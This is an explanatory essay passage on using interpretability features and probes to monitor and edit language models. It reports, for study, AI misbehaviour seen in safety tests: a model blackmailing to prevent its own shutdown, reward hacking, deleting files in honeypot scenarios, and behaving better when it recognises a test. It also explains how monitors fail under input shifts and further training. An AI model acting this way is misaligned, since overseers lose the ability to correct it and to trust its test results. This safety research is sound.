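These averages again hide differences between inputs. With 70 statements per category, removing the features high in both rankings changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations, 19% about inventors and none about classes of animal. According to the paper, the model may be more confident in some categories, so the same shift in logits doesn't change its answer there. Comparing these shifts across categories would test this.

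Removing these features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Someone who removed them to stop the model deceiving people would get a model that answers "False" more often.

A second probe detects code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. It was poorly suited to this kind of analysis because the SAE for its model, Qwen3-8B, preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the original activations. A monitor built from those features would therefore lack most of the information the probe uses.

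### When prediction is enough

The argument that a monitor only has to predict the behaviour is right when the thing to detect is in the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes that flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and finds that they complement ordinary classifiers, which use only the text. If such a probe flags the right prompts, it doesn't matter whether the model would have used the same features to write its answer.

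An internal signal that reliably accompanies a model's behaviour can be enough to raise an alarm, even if it doesn't cause that behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

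Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as arguing that a monitor with an imperfect signal adds value if its errors are not correlated with those of other safeguards. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful transcripts. Together they miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same transcripts.

But a correlation measured on one set of inputs may not hold on another. Henry mentions a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode a single concept until researchers examined it on a different dataset. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that shifts in the kind of input remain a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

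*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses several such failures in probes for truthfulness. In one case, a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training the probes on more varied styles restored nearly perfect detection, so the information was still present in the model. According to one account the paper cites, a new context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth. For example, suppose true statements differ from false ones by (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates true from false statements in the first context but gives both the same score in the second, where a probe with weights (0, 1) would work.

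A monitor can still fail when it reads a feature that causes the behaviour. If the behaviour always depends on that feature, the monitor should keep working as long as the feature keeps its direction. But in the redundant pair min(1, a + b), a monitor that reads only a misses every case caused by b alone, so a feature can cause the behaviour and still predict it poorly. A feature's effect can also weaken in a new context, as happened with Munigety's name features when the prompts were reworded.

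A feature that reliably predicts a behaviour is enough for a monitor that stops the response or calls a person. Suppressing the feature in response to an alarm requires evidence that suppression changes the behaviour on that input. An investigator who cites an active feature as the reason for what a model did needs the same evidence.

Training can also change what a feature predicts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites evidence that probes can degrade when training has rewarded a model for deception. Developers therefore have to retest a monitor after further training, even if the inputs stay the same.

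### Steering evaluation awareness in Claude

Some of the most direct evidence on released models concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 2025 tests that used 100 honeypot prompts. These are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, and more than 80% of its responses included a statement that it might be in a test.

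They then steered the model away from directions linked to evaluation awareness. Some directions were SAE features, and others were differences between activations for contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI talking to a user and one about an AI in a simulated test. Steering away from each direction made the model mention being tested less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5%. The highest rate was 8 to 9%, below the roughly 11% of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.

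The highest rate comes from the most effective of several directions, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical direction. However, steering with vectors of the same length along ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect wasn't just general damage to the model.

The effect depended heavily on the scenario:

| Test | Mentioned a test before steering | Misaligned before steering | Misaligned after steering |
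|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An average over the three tests would not describe any of them well. The sabotage result is also based on one or a few responses out of 50. The same kind of steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases raising its misalignment rate on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. A feature's importance can evidently change during training as well as between inputs.

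Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier version, ten for each honeypot prompt. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four features together separated aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but explained little of the variation between responses.

This is roughly the reverse of the pattern for the truth probe's best-aligned features, which predicted well but had small effects. The steered features may be about equally active on every honeypot prompt, in which case they could restrain the model on all of them without indicating where the restraint will fail. The steering may also have moved these features further than ordinary prompts do, as happened with the unknown-entity feature in Gemma.

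The steering results don't show that the model was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In one case, the steered model deleted files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an action, and the researchers couldn't rule out that steering had impaired its reasoning.

### Reading features in later Claude models

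In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in 2026 when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

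The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the method found evaluation awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary conversations, used as a control, so a result just above 5% means little. The rates also changed as expected when researchers steered awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is more convincing because it links the measurement to an intervention and is more than a correlation.

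Anthropic has also monitored its models during training. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts and looked for SAE features linked to concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. The features only need to be predictive to help choose which transcripts to examine further, but using them to explain why the model misbehaved would require more evidence.

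Researchers can't easily tell from a feature's description whether it will affect a model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent green. They are active on similar texts, promote similar tokens and are both active when a prompt asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature's connections led to features for colour codes in software. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

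Both features therefore matter, but on different prompts. The researchers found the difference using TWERA, the corpus-weighted score for connections between features. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rank the features. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the tokens that the features promote and their main connections improved the score to 0.355, which is useful but not enough to replace an ablation.

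The same problem came up in a safety test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could prevent its own shutdown through blackmail. Several features were related to desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. Anthropic suggests that this kind of analysis can help focus monitoring. But monitoring only that feature could be a mistake, because the test shows that strengthening it can produce blackmail, not that blackmail always involves it. The researchers also describe these results as preliminary.

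Developers increasingly want such methods for practical safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models fully, towards research that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their activations directly has become more urgent. Another is that Anthropic has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Monitoring requires reliable prediction on new inputs, while investigating an incident requires evidence about what caused it.

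Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These tools are in demand but not necessarily well tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the original activations at one layer, and measures how much of the right answer's probability recovers. They then tried to replace each fact by editing the weights of different MLP layers.

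The tracing results were not useful for choosing which layer to edit. Editing layers other than those where tracing had located a fact could still replace it. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

This is understandable because tracing and editing do different things. Tracing tests where restoring existing information is enough to recover the answer, while an edit adds new information and can do so anywhere that later layers will use it. The installation and removal tests described earlier can disagree for much the same reason.

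Later work suggests that the method of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues (2024), compared methods that select components by how much they affect the output with one that selects the components that retrieve a fact. Edits to the retrieval components were more robust to changes in question format and had fewer side effects. So the 2023 result is a good reason not to choose an edit by causal tracing alone, but it doesn't show that understanding a mechanism is useless for editing.

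### Rewriting one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried a more direct edit with VPD, their method for splitting weight matrices into parts. They wanted their small language model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". A colon usually isn't part of an emoticon, so a rule that always puts "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text.

They found six parts in one MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity elsewhere. They changed only one. The researchers kept the direction it reads, v, and replaced the one it writes, u, with a multiple of the direction that raises the logit of "o":

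W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this part's reading is negative on emoticons. With a reading of −2 and an α of 3, the edited part adds 6 units of ô.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and edited models. They measured this separately over the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and over all tokens in the dataset where the part had no causal importance. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. They trained the LoRA to predict "o" and penalised changes to the surrounding tokens.

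| Comparison with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The hand edit worked, and people can see exactly what it changed, but ordinary training did better once it had enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and acknowledge that they chose a task with a few dedicated parts in the model. They think hand editing is most promising when training examples are scarce or people need to understand the edit.

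A part's causal importance before an edit is also an incomplete guide to the edit's side effects, because it applies to what the part wrote originally. Suppose the part has a reading of −0.1 on an ordinary colon. Removing the original part may make no difference there, so its importance is 0. After the edit, with α at 3, the same reading adds 0.3 units of ô, which could affect a close prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that side effects may also arise because the model has one more layer between the edit and the output.

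Their success also doesn't show that the chosen part was necessary for predicting emoticons, because five other parts also respond to emoticons and deleting one of the six might have changed little. The removal experiments by Christensen and Smith and by Cao and colleagues had mixed results.

Like any other global score, an edit's average side effect can hide large changes on rare inputs. An average divergence of 0.001 per token could mean a tiny change on every token or a divergence of 10 on one token in 10,000. Before relying on an edit, a developer would need to look at the largest changes and the kinds of text where they occur.

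### "This feature does not matter"

Someone might want to ignore a feature in a safety review because ablating it never had a large effect. How much does that establish? Suppose a large effect means any change above 1 logit, and let p be the fraction of all relevant inputs on which the feature has one. If a researcher draws n inputs independently, the probability of seeing no large effect is

(1 − p)ⁿ

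The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make this outcome only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no large effects in 3,000 inputs, the limit is 0.1%. A service that handles a million similar prompts a day could still see up to 1,000 large effects daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the researcher would need 3 million inputs without a large effect. If one large effect turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

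Feature B from the earlier example has a large effect on 1% of inputs. A sample of 300 would include none of those inputs about 5% of the time, as the rule predicts. Removing features changed none of 70 answers about classes of animal, but by the same rule the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 4%. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypots, so its true rate could be as high as about 3%, if those prompts are independent draws from a wider set.

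Test inputs can easily fail to be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates and a feature's effect depends only on the template, the researcher has in effect tested 30 inputs, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.1%. This is a realistic concern, since Wu and colleagues found circuits that depended strongly on the template. Using many tokens from the same document raises the same problem.

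Testing many features causes another. Suppose 10,000 features each have a large effect on 0.1% of inputs. About 500 of them would show none in a sample of 3,000, and a researcher who looked only for apparently harmless features would pick exactly those. To have 95% confidence in all 10,000 limits at once, the researcher can divide the allowed 5% error among the features:

limit = −ln(0.05 / 10,000) / n ≈ 12.2/n

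For 3,000 inputs that is about 0.4%, four times the limit for a single feature chosen in advance.

### Inputs unlike the sample

The rule of three limits how often large effects occur among inputs like those in the sample. Suppose a feature matters only in legal questions, which make up 0.01% of the test data. A sample of 3,000 would contain no legal question about 74% of the time. If a law firm then uses the model and half of its prompts are legal questions, the feature matters for half of the firm's prompts, and the limit, though correct for the test data, does not apply to them.

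A limit can carry over if the new inputs are not too different. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in the new setting as in the old one, large effects can be at most r times as common:

new limit = r × 3/n

With 3,000 inputs and an r of 10, the limit is 1%. In the legal example, r is 5,000, so the limit is above 100% and uninformative. The limit is also uninformative for any input that had no chance of appearing in the original sample. Someone deliberately looking for unusual prompts can concentrate on these cases, so a limit based on random sampling offers little reassurance against such a search.

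In Sonnet 4.5's honeypot results, the 3% upper limit on misaligned actions applied to a model that usually recognised the scenarios as tests. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to as much as 8 to 9%. Steering is artificial, so this isn't an estimate for real use, but it shows how a result can depend on a condition that nearly every input in the sample shared.

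Separate ablations can't show that it is safe to delete several features together, however many inputs a developer tests. In the redundant pair, a million inputs where b is present would give a very low limit for a, yet a would matter as soon as someone removed b. VPD's adversarial ablations found combinations that were very harmful.

### What to report about one feature

A claim about one feature should therefore include enough detail for someone else to judge where it applies:

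- The inputs, including where they came from, how the researcher sampled them, how many were independent and which kinds of text were missing.
- The baseline, the token positions, and whether the rest of the model was intact or already altered.
- The output measure, with a threshold for a "large" effect that the researcher chose before seeing the results.
- The spread of effects, with their signs, so that an average gain doesn't hide reversed samples.
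- The worst cases, including how hard anyone looked for them. Inputs found by a deliberate search belong in a separate count, because the rule of three assumes random sampling.

Such a claim about a harmless-looking feature in an imaginary customer-service model might read as follows. Setting the feature to zero at every token changed the logit difference between refusing and complying by an average of 0.02 (standard deviation 0.1) on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from one month of English traffic. The largest change was 0.8, so with 95% confidence, changes above 1 occur on at most 0.1% of prompts from that traffic. A separate search through 50,000 prompts in other languages found a change of 2.3 on a complaint written in Welsh.
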